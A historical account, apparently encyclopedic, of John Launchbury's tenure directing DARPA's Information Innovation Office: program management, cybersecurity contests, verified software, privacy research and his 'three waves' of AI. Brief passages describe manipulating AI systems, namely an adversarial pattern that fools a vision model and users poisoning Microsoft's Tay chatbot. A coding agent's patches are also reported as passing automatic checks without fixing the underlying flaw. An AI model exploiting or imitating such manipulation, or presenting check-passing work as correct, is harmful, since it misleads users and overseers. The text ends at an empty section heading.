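# John Launchbury as director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, 2015–2017

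## Launchbury's job and the office he ran

John Launchbury is a British and American computer scientist who directed the Information Innovation Office (I2O) of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from September 2015 until 2017. DARPA funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, and I2O was its office for software, data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. While Launchbury ran it, the office held a public contest between machines that find and repair software flaws, continued programs in verified software and data privacy, and began a program on AI systems that can explain their decisions. He also publicly described AI in terms of three "waves".

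It is hard to judge how much of the office's work to credit to Launchbury, because DARPA leaves so much to the people below its office directors.

### How DARPA turns an idea into a program

President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent and create technological surprise. It has no laboratories of its own and pays others to do its research. Gallo (2018), in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, an overview for Congress, reported more than 200 government employees, including almost 100 program managers, who oversaw a budget of roughly $3 billion a year. In fiscal 2016, companies did nearly 70% of the research by value and universities about 14%. Urban (2016), in *DARPA S&T Program*, reported around 250 programs and 2,000 contracts and other agreements, or about two and a half programs per manager.

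I2O was one of the six technical offices that divide this work. In May 2026 DARPA turned it back into the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026), a name that dates to the 1960s, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026).

A program normally begins with a program manager, who joins DARPA temporarily from a university, a company or another agency. The usual term is four or five years, and staff identity badges show the date it ends, according to the booklet *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016). The manager reads the literature, visits researchers, holds workshops and may issue a formal request for information. A small trial contract, or "seedling", can test the central idea before anyone commits to a full program.

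Next the manager has to win approval, which can take months of redrafting. The case must answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s, drew up:

- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
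- What are the risks, the payoffs and the cost?
- What midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

The manager presents the case first within the technical office and then to an agency-wide tech council. The agency's director and deputy director make the decision, without a vote by the council. DARPA defends this as a way to avoid the safe compromises that committees tend to reach.

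The public learns of the program only then, through a broad agency announcement that describes the goals and invites proposals. Angelos Keromytis (2017), an I2O program manager, described the next steps to academic researchers in a January briefing, *DARPA I2O Demystified*. An industry day follows the announcement, then short abstracts, full proposals, awards and contract negotiations. After a kickoff meeting, the program goes through site visits, evaluations and reviews until "transition", when a military service or a company takes up the results. DARPA can also set a grand challenge, a competition that anyone may enter.

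Government experts review the proposals, but the DARPA manager does not have to follow their advice. At the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic science, program managers by contrast mostly inherit existing programs and follow the rankings of review panels. Gallo notes that DARPA managers may use peer review but do not have to, and that they in effect choose and end projects. The managers write the milestones before work starts, and a team that misses them can lose its funding partway through.

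### What an office director decides

A DARPA office director ranks between the program managers and the agency's director. DARPA's biography of Launchbury listed his duties as setting the office's strategy, staffing it, and working with program managers to develop new programs and pass on their results. He could also stop a proposal, because in the standard process, which *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* by Cheney and Van Atta describes, a program needs the office director's approval before it goes to the agency's director.

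Hiring is probably the strongest of these powers. If topics come from program managers, whoever hires the managers largely determines the topics, and an office cannot start work it would like to support until it finds someone willing to run it. Launchbury described the job in similar terms while he held it. "There are no marching orders," he said in DARPA's booklet. "The marching orders are: create innovation." He also believed that if none of the office's programs failed, the office was not being ambitious enough.

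That is how the agency prefers to describe itself, but the description needs some correction. Cheney and Van Atta studied the origins of nine DARPA programs and found that they varied considerably. Sometimes an agency director or office director had the interest first and recruited a program manager to build a program around it. Their sample leans toward the late 1980s and early 2000s, and they warn that direction from the top was unusually strong in the later period, under agency director Tony Tether, so their findings can't establish what happened in I2O in 2016. A former program manager from the Tether years recalled in *The DARPA Model* that the office director acted more like a coach, helping prepare two programs for approval, and that Tether made the final decision.

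It is reasonable to assume that Launchbury backed any program DARPA approved during his directorship and helped shape it to some extent, but saying that he designed it would take further evidence. The head of DARPA had the final say. Arati Prabhakar held that post when Launchbury became director of I2O, and Inside Defense reported that Steven Walker was acting head from January 2017.

Short terms also make credit harder to assign. Managers, office directors and programs all turn over every few years, so an office director spends much of the time supervising work a predecessor approved and leaves other work for a successor to finish.

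### Launchbury's career

Launchbury took a first-class degree in mathematics at Oxford in 1985 and a doctorate in computing at Glasgow, where he stayed on as a lecturer and contributed to the design of Haskell. In Haskell, a functional programming language, programs consist of mathematical functions, and the computer works out a value only when something needs it. In 1993 he published a formal description of this "lazy" evaluation. He and Simon Peyton Jones also worked out how such a language could handle files, screens and changing data while keeping its mathematical character. Such programs are easier to reason about, which leads naturally to formal methods, techniques for proving mathematically that software has stated properties. He moved to Oregon in 1994, became a professor there, and in 1999 founded Galois, a company that, in the words of USENIX's *John Launchbury*, applied "functional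 programming and formal methods" to information security. One of its products was Cryptol, a language for specifying and checking cryptographic software, which Galois first designed for the National Security Agency.

Launchbury joined DARPA as a program manager in July 2014 and took over programs that were already running. Galois' *John Launchbury to Join DARPA as Program Manager* names two of them: High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), on verified software for vehicles and other equipment, and PROCEED, on computing with data that stays encrypted. He became director of the office in September 2015.

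Daniel Kaufman had directed I2O earlier in the decade. Brian Pierce, an engineer from the defense company Raytheon, seems to have been acting director before Launchbury's appointment. An undated biography from the Potomac Officers Club gives Pierce that title and dates the end of his first term as deputy director to June 2015. By July 2016 Pierce was deputy director again, under Launchbury, and he later succeeded him. ARLIS, the research center Pierce joined afterwards, lists him as deputy director and then director between 2014 and 2019, and NDIA's *Brian Pierce, Ph.D* (2018) lists him as director by March 2018.

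The month of the handover is less certain, because Galois' *John Launchbury* gives only the year 2017 for his return to the company. His directorship therefore lasted at least sixteen months and at most a little over two years. He returned as chief scientist, and Galois announced that he would work with government and industry on critical systems that are provably safe and secure.

Galois was a DARPA contractor. Its *2017 Highlights* include Jana, a data service that keeps its contents encrypted at all times. Galois built Jana under Brandeis, the privacy program that Launchbury had led. Movement between the agency and its contractors is common. DARPA reports that quite a few of its program managers had previously worked on its contracts, and Gallo relays a related criticism, that current and former managers find the new ones, which may keep recruitment within one network of researchers.

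### The portfolio in January 2017

Keromytis's briefing, given sixteen months into Launchbury's directorship, is the fullest public account of the office's work. It grouped 41 programs under three thrusts, each with a slogan.

Cyber, or "win at cyber", had 22 programs. Ten aimed to build security into systems from the start, six to keep systems working during an attack, and six to plan and act in what the military calls the cyber domain. HACMS and the Cyber Grand Challenge, the contest between flaw-finding machines, belonged to the first group. Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS), in the second, aimed to spot attacks on the US power grid and speed up recovery from them. Plan X, in the third, was building displays and planning tools for military cyber operations.

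Analytics, or "understand the world", had 16 programs. Big Mechanism had computers read the research literature on Ras, a protein involved in cancer, and piece together the causal relationships it contains. Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents dealt with languages that have little material for translation software to learn from. Brandeis was also listed here, although its subject was privacy and DARPA's budget staff put it with the security programs.

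Symbiosis, or "partner with machines", had three:

- Explainable AI
- Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning
- Communicating with Computers, which looked for ways to talk to a machine that rely less on the keyboard

The thrust that carried the office's most explicit ambitions for AI had only three of its 41 programs, about 7%. That share understates how much of the office's work involved AI. Among the analytics programs, Big Mechanism needed software that could read, and Data-Driven Discovery of Models involved machine learning.

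The grouping may have been Launchbury's work. In October 2015, a month after he took over, an I2O official told Federal Times that the office had two thrusts, one for empowering people who work with information and one for trustworthy computing. The official placed data analytics and human-machine partnership in the first and called the partnership an important growth area. By January 2017, human-machine partnership was a separate thrust. The director was responsible for office strategy, so Launchbury probably at least approved the change, but the office was already interested in human-machine partnership when he arrived.

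Funding gives a second, rougher measure. DARPA breaks down its research budget by program rather than by office, so its figures give no total for I2O. The nearest heading is Information and Communications Technology, for which DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists $331.7 million in fiscal 2016 and $353.6 million in fiscal 2017. That heading includes hardware work, such as tiny chips that expose counterfeit electronic parts. It covers only applied research, so it excludes any I2O program that DARPA funded as basic research.

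| Part of the heading ($ million) | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information assurance and survivability | 209.6 | 255.1 | 260.8 |
| Language understanding and symbiotic automation | 46.5 | 56.0 | 82.1 |

Security received most of the money in both years. The request for fiscal 2018, dated May 2017, would have raised the language and symbiosis line by almost half, and DARPA attributed the increase in the overall heading to new programs on machine learning. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) shows that the agency had renamed that line for artificial intelligence by March 2019. The budget had therefore begun to shift toward AI by the last year of Launchbury's directorship, although the office still spent most of its money on security.

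Individual programs were small by defense standards. HACMS received $20.5 million in fiscal 2016 and $13.0 million in fiscal 2017. In those years, Brandeis received $17.6 million and $19.0 million, and the Cyber Grand Challenge received $11.3 million and $6.6 million under the security line, in addition to earlier money from another part of the budget.

### Who started what

Four of these programs matter most for judging Launchbury's time as director, and three of them began before he took the job.

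| Program | Start | Program manager | Relation to his directorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | 2012 | Kathleen Fisher; Launchbury from 2014 | Before |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | 2013 | Mike Walker | Before; final held during it |
| Brandeis | Announced March 2015 | Launchbury | Before, while he was a program manager |
| Explainable AI | Announced 2016; research from 2017 | David Gunning | During |

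Launchbury started Brandeis as a program manager, the role DARPA treats as the source of its ideas, so that program is the one most closely tied to him personally. Explainable AI is most closely tied to his directorship. According to DARPA, Gunning joined I2O in December 2015, three months after Launchbury took charge of the office and its hiring. Gunning already had research interests in AI and in what the agency called human-computer symbiosis.

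## Programs to find software flaws, prevent them and protect private data

In February 2017 Launchbury explained to members of the Pacific Council on International Policy why computers were so easy to attack. "For many years, we have been building vulnerable software on top of vulnerable software," he said, according to the Pacific Council's *Cyber Threats are Among the Most Serious Facing the U.S* (2017). He added that many organizations accepted the risk because failing to secure a system did not yet cost them enough to justify paying for security in advance. He did not expect any single technology to fix these problems.

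Launchbury gave DARPA three goals: to harden systems against attack, to get work done on systems that are still insecure, and to win against adversaries in the cyber domain. These match the three groups of cyber programs in Keromytis's briefing a month earlier. Launchbury added that it was almost impossible to tell who had launched an attack. He hoped that Active Authentication, a program that recognized computer users by how they typed and moved the mouse, would help. Prabhakar had told Congress that commercial products with millions of users already included versions of it (*Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs*, 2016).

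Launchbury was more hopeful than the diagnosis suggests. In the abstract of *Cyber Security*, another talk that month, he wrote that recent progress in the best systems gave hope that "we are no longer facing an impossible task" (Launchbury, 2017). Two programs he inherited, the Cyber Grand Challenge and HACMS, offer a way to test that claim.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA (2016) cited estimates that a software flaw lasts ten months on average before someone finds and patches it. Mike Walker, the program manager, wanted machines to find and patch flaws in seconds. On August 4, 2016, seven cyber reasoning systems competed in Las Vegas for about nine hours and 96 rounds, while their builders watched and could not intervene. The program had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM.

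Every machine ran its own copy of the same network services. These were small programs written for the contest with flaws in them, and the machines received them in compiled form with no earlier access to them. Each machine searched for inputs that triggered a flaw. It then had to prove the flaw on a rival's copy, either by crashing the program in a controlled way, which represented taking over a computer, or by reading four bytes from protected memory, which represented stealing a secret. To defend itself, a machine could replace its own copy with a repaired one, and a referee sent thousands of ordinary requests to check that the repaired program still worked.

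Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they and the other organizers scored the game. For each service in each round, a machine earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the service lost functions or used too much time or memory.
- Security was 2, or 1 if any rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals against which the machine proved a flaw.

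The maximum was therefore 400 points, the figure in the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*. If a machine kept a service at 0.9 availability, no rival broke into it, and the machine proved the flaw against three of its six rivals, it earned 100 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 270 points. A machine that did not change the service and attacked no rivals earned 200 points, or 100 if a rival broke in.

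Installing a repair took the service offline and reduced its score to zero for one round. If a rival was breaking in every round, a good repair lost 100 points once and gained 100 in every round after that. If nobody ever broke in, it lost 200 points and gained nothing. Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services, so many precautionary repairs lost points.

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points. Xandra came second with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish third with 254,452. In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzzyll (2016) reworked the raw data and found that a machine that did nothing would have scored about 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. The estimate for the idle machine may be too high, since some attacks that failed against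 repaired services might have worked against unrepaired ones. Still, the final ranking is weak evidence of how well the machines could defend a network.

The repairs are also hard to interpret. The organizers wanted machines to diagnose and correct each flaw, and they penalized slow or bulky replacement programs to discourage general-purpose defenses. But they had padded the small original programs with unnecessary data and computation. Teams learned to strip out the padding, so they could add general defenses with little penalty.

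The individual flaws the machines found are better evidence. One machine found and proved a version of "crackaddr", a flaw in the Sendmail email program that researchers had studied because automatic tools kept missing it. The machines also found flaws that the designers had not planted.

Mayhem then played the best human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of 15. Walker had said that any other result "would be shocking". According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA*, he also said that the contest's prototypes worked only on a very simple research operating system, used huge amounts of computing power on small example services, and found bugs that were less complex than real ones.

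### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) used real software, which dealt with the main weakness Walker had described. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the challenge's final using the organizers' database, the teams' code and discussions with the teams. Some of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 |
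|---|---|---|
| Software | Small programs written for the contest | Open-source projects in C and Java |
| Task | Attack rivals and defend against them | Find flaws and repair them |
| Large language models | None | Central to most systems |
| Running time | About 9 hours | About 143 hours |
| Flaws found | In 20 of 82 services | 54 of 63 planted flaws |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because a flaw counted in 2016 only if an attack worked against a rival that might already have repaired it. The seven finalists also patched 43 of the planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In a clear advance on 2016, the systems also found previously unknown flaws in software that people use. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the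 systems patched 12.

When Zhang and colleagues tested fuzzing, a standard technique that runs a program on many altered inputs, it found 34 of the same 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing missed, often because a language model could infer from the code what form an input had to take.

Reliability mattered as much as it had in 2016. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

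Repairing flaws was less reliable than finding them. About 80% of the patches from each of the top two teams were correct, compared with less than a third from each of two other finalists. In a separate test, the researchers gave a general coding agent proof of each flaw and asked it for a repair. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, including some that stopped the crash without fixing its cause. The test shows that passing automatic checks does not prove that a repair is correct, although newer models probably do better than the one tested, which was from early 2025.

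### HACMS and proofs about software

HACMS tried to keep flaws out of vehicle software. Its main published account is *The HACMS program* (2017) by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the program in succession. The program assumed an attacker who had the source code and every design document but no physical access to the vehicle. It concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

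Much of the work relied on seL4, a microkernel that an Australian team had already verified. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the computer. The team wrote a formal specification of what seL4 should do and proved that its C code always does it. The code therefore cannot overrun a buffer or use memory it has already released, two flaws that attackers commonly exploit. Further proofs showed that seL4 enforces its access controls, that it can prevent programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other, and that the compiled version behaves like the C code.

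All of this depends on assumptions. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct. A specification can also omit something that matters, and a proof about the kernel does not remove flaws from the programs that run on it, although the kernel can confine the damage. Verification does not address weak passwords, careless configuration or dishonest users. Fisher and colleagues cite CompCert, a verified compiler, as an example. Random testing in 2011 found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. In its verified middle stages, the testers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

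A "red team" of professional attackers tested the vehicles at the start of the program and after each phase. At the start they took control of a small quadcopter in flight, and Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they also easily took over Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

Engineers then rebuilt the software. In the second phase, the computer directing each aircraft's mission ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including communication with the ground. The other held Linux and ordinary camera software that nobody had verified. The red team had six weeks and the source code but could not break in remotely. The organizers then gave them administrator access inside the Linux partition, and they still could not get out of it or disturb the flight controls. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from that partition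 during flight and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

Six weeks of failed attacks by one team would be weak evidence of security by themselves. The proofs are stronger evidence within their limits, because they apply to every possible input, including those the red team never tried. The test added a check on the assumptions behind the proofs, which the proofs themselves could not establish.

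Prabhakar described the result to Congress as devices that were effectively "unhackable" for specified properties, and the qualification matters. The researchers proved three main properties of the rebuilt quadcopter:

- Its software never misuses memory.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

No remote attacker can make the software violate these properties as long as the assumptions hold. An attacker could still jam the radio, since the third property covers only messages that arrive. An attacker who stole the operator's credentials could presumably send commands that the aircraft would obey.

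Designing and writing seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years. Proving it correct took another 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof, and the team spent nine more person-years on its tools. In the standard test of passing a message between programs, seL4 was about 10% slower than a comparable unverified kernel. CompCert took only three person-years in all, partly because it is easier to state what a correct compiler does than what a correct kernel does. Because verification took so much work, Fisher and colleagues recommended verifying only the components on which a system's security depends, and developing the proof alongside the code.

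They also wrote that society had traditionally not held software authors responsible for their mistakes, and that verification might become a good investment if some companies had to pay for the damage. Some interest followed within the government. HACMS researchers studied uses of their methods in ground robots, ships' control systems and satellites, and Congress later directed the Defense Department to study similar methods.

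### Brandeis and private data

Verified software can keep intruders out, but it does not limit what a legitimate recipient learns from the data. Brandeis, the program Launchbury had started himself, addressed this gap. DARPA (2015) named it after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who had helped develop the idea of a right to privacy.

People who wanted to share data safely had two main choices, and DARPA considered both inadequate. They could remove names and other details, but birth date, zip code and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans, according to research by Latanya Sweeney. Or they could trust the recipient to protect the data, but thieves might still steal it. Launchbury wanted "a third option" that would let people use data without giving up privacy. Researchers could then compare patients' genes with how well treatments worked, for instance, and companies could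 share details of cyberattacks as they happened.

The program had four technical areas, which EPIC (2015), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, listed in a letter to DARPA:

- privacy-preserving computation
- human data interaction, or helping people understand and control what they share
- experimental systems on which to try the ideas
- metrics and analysis, to measure how well they worked

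Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from data they do not show each other. Suppose three companies want to know how many cyberattacks they suffered in total, but none will reveal its own number. Each company splits its number into three random shares that add up to it, keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
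|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (4 attacks) | 12 | −15 | 7 |
| Company B (7 attacks) | −3 | 20 | −10 |
| Company C (9 attacks) | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Published sum | 14 | 6 | 0 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to 20, the correct total. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so a single share reveals nothing.

The answer can still give people away. If A and B compare notes, they can subtract their own 11 attacks from 20 and learn C's number. Differential privacy addresses this by adding randomness, so that a result hardly depends on any one person's data. Formally, a procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S,

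P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. For example, in a survey that asks people whether they have ever taken drugs, each person could privately flip a coin and answer truthfully if it lands heads. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has taken drugs then says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and a yes does not prove that the person has taken drugs. Researchers can still estimate the share of the group that has. If 40% say yes, the true share p satisfies 0.25 + 0.5p = 0.4, which gives an estimate of 30%. The coin flips make this estimate less accurate, especially in small groups.

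The research institute SRI planned to use both techniques to protect data within large organizations, according to Shephard Media's *SRI gets DARPA data privacy contract*. Biometric Update's *SRI wins DARPA contract exploring data privacy technologies* reported that the contract was worth $8.5 million.

Galois, the company Launchbury had founded, won two Brandeis contracts. Galois (2015) announced the first in December 2015, worth $6.3 million, for its encrypted data service, Jana. Washington Technology's *Galois wins $6.2M contract to support DARPA data privacy program* (2016) reported the other in February 2016, for measuring the privacy, performance and usefulness of the program's systems. Launchbury was director of I2O on both dates.

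Jana, which combined secure computation with ordinary relational databases, is the best-documented outcome. Galois (2020), the contractor, announced the project's completion after four and a half years and said, in its own assessment, that the work had produced technical innovations and real-world applications.

Some observers doubted that a military agency was the right one to build privacy tools. DARPA had developed digital surveillance under Total Information Awareness after the September 11 attacks, and Kaufman (2015), in *DARPA's Brandeis Project Focuses on Technologies for Privacy*, called Brandeis a complete reversal. Tucker (2015), in *Can the Military Fix Your Privacy Problem?*, noted that Brandeis covered data that people knowingly gave to someone else but excluded data collected as a by-product of using a network. Tucker argued that this ruled out any tool that might interfere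 with military or police surveillance.

Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Tucker he could trust the government to do the work if it published the research. But he considered tracking without consent the bigger problem, and Brandeis would not help with that. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute warned citizens and courts against accepting mass data collection just because clever technology supposedly made it safe.

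In September 2015, EPIC filed a records request for the program's contracts, its rules for handling data and any records of sharing that data with other agencies. It argued that the lack of information about SRI's contract raised serious questions about how DARPA would carry out the program.

DARPA had partly anticipated these concerns. Its call for proposals preferred open-source work, which outsiders could inspect, and Sanchez found that "somewhat reassuring". This preference did not settle how much the government itself should be able to see, a question Launchbury raised in his Pacific Council talk when he asked how to balance private interests against public oversight. "We're really struggling with this," he said.

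## How Launchbury explained AI: the three waves

Launchbury began describing AI as three waves in 2015, the year he became director of I2O. He wanted a way to understand the sudden growth of machine learning and to put the office's research in context, as he recalled in the abstract of a later talk, which Galois published in 2023. He explained the waves most fully in a talk that DARPA released as a video in early 2017. Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance*, dated March 1, 2017, calls the video recent. Launchbury probably wrote the talk a few months earlier, because in the published text, Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, he says the Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016 happened "this year".

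The text defines artificial intelligence as "a programmed ability to process information". Almost any computer program meets that definition, so the account depends mostly on four abilities by which Launchbury compared systems. Prabhakar, in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as head of DARPA, defined the same four:

- perceiving rich, complex and subtle information
- learning within an environment
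- abstracting, to create new meanings
- reasoning, to plan and to decide

Launchbury described abstraction as taking knowledge discovered at one level and applying it at another. He rated the waves roughly as follows.

| | First wave: handcrafted knowledge | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation (a goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Very little | Strong | Through a model of the world |
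| Learning | None | Strong, with much data | From few examples |
| Abstracting | None | None | Perhaps |
| Reasoning | Strong on narrow problems | Minimal | Through a model of the world |

### Rules written by experts

In a first-wave system, experts write what they know about a subject as rules, and the computer works out what follows from them in a particular case. Launchbury's examples included scheduling programs, chess programs and TurboTax, the American tax software. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and TurboTax applies them to the user's figures. It can interpret a wage statement but little else, and it does not learn.

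Launchbury credited these methods with the success of the Cyber Grand Challenge and did not consider them obsolete, but they did badly in the natural world. In DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless cars, no car got further than eight miles along a course of about 150. The vision systems could not classify a dark shape ahead as a shadow or a rock. Five cars finished a year later, and Launchbury attributed the change to machine learning. According to Prabhakar's slides, an algorithm used probabilities to interpret the sensor data, learned the terrain and mapped out the best surface to drive on.

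### How neural networks separate things

In the second wave, engineers build a statistical model of a problem and train it on data. Such models work well for recognizing voices and faces. Launchbury pointed out that engineers do a lot of work to design and tune the model, contrary to the popular idea that the computer simply learns by itself.

He explained the method's success with the manifold hypothesis. Each piece of data can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for every measurement, so a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space would look like static. Images of a handwritten four fill only a tiny part of it, and small changes in slant or thickness lead from one to the next. The hypothesis is that natural data clump together on smooth surfaces, called manifolds, that have far fewer dimensions than the space around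 them. A system has to separate two such clumps to tell fours from nines.

The clumps may be so tangled that no simple boundary divides them. Launchbury showed two intertwined spirals and a network that separated them by "stretching and squashing" the space. He called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids". Each layer performs calculations on the results of the layer before, and after perhaps twenty layers the clumps are cleanly separated.

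Two rings are a simpler example than his spirals. One class of points lies on a circle of radius 1, and the other on a circle of radius 3 with the same center. No straight line can separate them, because any line with the whole outer ring on one side has the inner ring on that side too. The squared distance from the center, x² + y², is 1 for every point on the inner ring and 9 for every point on the outer ring.

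| Point (x, y) | Ring | x² + y² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Inner | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Inner | 1 |
| (0, 3) | Outer | 9 |
| (1.8, 2.4) | Outer | 9 |

The calculation squashes each ring to a single number, and a threshold of 5 separates them.

A person chose this formula, but a network has to find one through training. Suppose the network computes ax² + by² and starts with a = 1 and b = 0. The point (0, 3) then scores 0, and the network wrongly assigns it to the inner ring. Each small increase in b raises the score, and the answer becomes correct once b exceeds 5/9. A real network adjusts a very large number of such values together. Launchbury described engineers starting with random calculations, comparing each answer with the one they want, adjusting the values slightly, and repeating this 50,000 or 100,000 times.

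### "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable"

Launchbury's main complaint about second-wave systems was that they perform well repeatedly and then produce something bizarre. One system captioned a photograph "A young boy is holding a baseball bat." According to Breaking Defense's *Jammers, Not Terminators* (2016), the photograph showed a baby clutching a toothbrush, and Prabhakar used the same example in May 2016. She said such systems go wrong in ways no human would. Users cannot predict from an average error rate when the next mistake will come or how strange it will be, which matters more for a weapon than for photo-captioning software.

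People can cause these errors deliberately. In Launchbury's second example, a vision system correctly recognized a panda. An engineer then studied the network's calculations, designed a faint pattern to exploit them and added it to the picture. The picture looked the same to people, but the system was now 99% certain that the animal was a gibbon.

The two rings suggest how this can happen. The threshold of 5 puts a point at radius 2.2 with the inner ring and a point at radius 2.3 with the outer one, although there was no training data near either point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many tiny changes can add up and move a picture across such a boundary.

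His third example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft took it down after 24 hours. Launchbury concluded that developers must be very careful about what data reaches a system that keeps learning. He also objected to how much data training took. A handwriting system needed 50,000 to 100,000 examples, while a child may need only one or two.

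Launchbury's background in formal methods gave him a further reason for concern. In *Keynote Presentation*, Launchbury (2017) noted the irony that demand for verification was spreading to AI just as it was becoming feasible to verify ordinary systems software. The HACMS researchers could state exactly what it means for a program never to misuse memory, but it was unclear how to define correct face recognition, so there was nothing definite to prove. He gave a similar keynote, "Assuring AI", to programming-language researchers that September. In *Artificial Intelligence at ICFP*, a doctoral student's account of the conference, Ścibior (2017) agreed that the problem was pressing and reported no feasible solutions so far.

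### The third wave

Launchbury's remedy was a system that builds models to explain what it perceives. The only true explanation a second-wave system could give for labeling a picture "cat" is that "cat" had the highest probability. He wanted a system that could explain the label by saying that the animal has ears, paws and fur.

Such a model might also reduce the need for data. In his handwriting example, the system has a model of how a hand moves to form each digit. Given an unfamiliar mark, it checks how closely the movements for a four would reproduce it, does the same for a nine, and picks the better match. One or two examples of each digit may be enough, because the model already contains knowledge about hands that a second-wave system would have to learn from thousands of pictures.

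In that example, however, people seem to have supplied the model. Launchbury expected later systems to learn for themselves how to structure their models, and he acknowledged that this would take a lot of work. He also described the third wave as a way to combine the first two.

Even the third wave's name was unsettled. A co-founder of the AI company Cogitai, who had heard Launchbury present the scheme, wrote in the blog post *Three Waves of AI* (2016) that it was reasonably close to his own view. But he called the third wave "continual learning" and stressed systems that keep acquiring skills without a well-defined task.

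Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI?* (2018) was more sharply critical, calling the framework "a bit of a rhetorical trick". It argued that leaving out the dead ends in AI's history made the third wave seem inevitable, so that people would ask when it would arrive rather than whether it could. It added that nobody knew how humans manage explainable recognition, and warned that requiring explanations people can follow would rule out useful systems whose methods are too complex for them. The first point is fair, because Launchbury's scheme presents two waves of existing technology and a third that was still a research goal as one sequence.

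Launchbury opened the talk by setting aside "hype and bluster" about a singularity, in which AI would surpass human abilities and perhaps displace humanity. He promised a more level-headed approach but gave no argument against a singularity, and he did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI. The dangers he covered were mistakes, manipulation and bad training data. He mentioned a DARPA ship that could spend a couple of months at sea without human direction, but only as an example of what second-wave methods could do.

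### How DARPA used the idea

The waves became DARPA's standard way of talking about AI. Prabhakar's slides use the same scheme and most of the same examples, including Tay, so they date from 2016 or early January 2017. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, Gunning used the waves to introduce his own program and others in the office, including Big Mechanism. He labeled the three waves "describe", "predict" and "explain". By July 2019, Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, had changed "predict" to "recognize", according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019).

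The largest use of the three-wave framework came after Launchbury left. In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years, which aimed for a third wave of "contextual adaptation" (DARPA, 2018). Closely following Launchbury's reasoning, DARPA said that second-wave systems needed large amounts of good data, did not adapt to changing conditions, offered few guarantees of performance and could not explain their results.

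The $2 billion covered both existing and new programs, and only part of it was for the third wave. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that the campaign would also put second-wave methods on firmer foundations and apply them more widely. Among the newer programs, Lifelong Learning Machines was meant to produce systems that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Machine Common Sense had two approaches, one modeled on how infants learn about objects, places and other people, and one that built a store of everyday knowledge by reading the web. Highnam expected the real breakthrough to come only when machines acquired common sense.

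AI Next is good evidence that Launchbury's vocabulary lasted, but weaker evidence that he influenced the budget, because his successors chose the programs and how much to spend on them.

### The second wave's limits in late 2026

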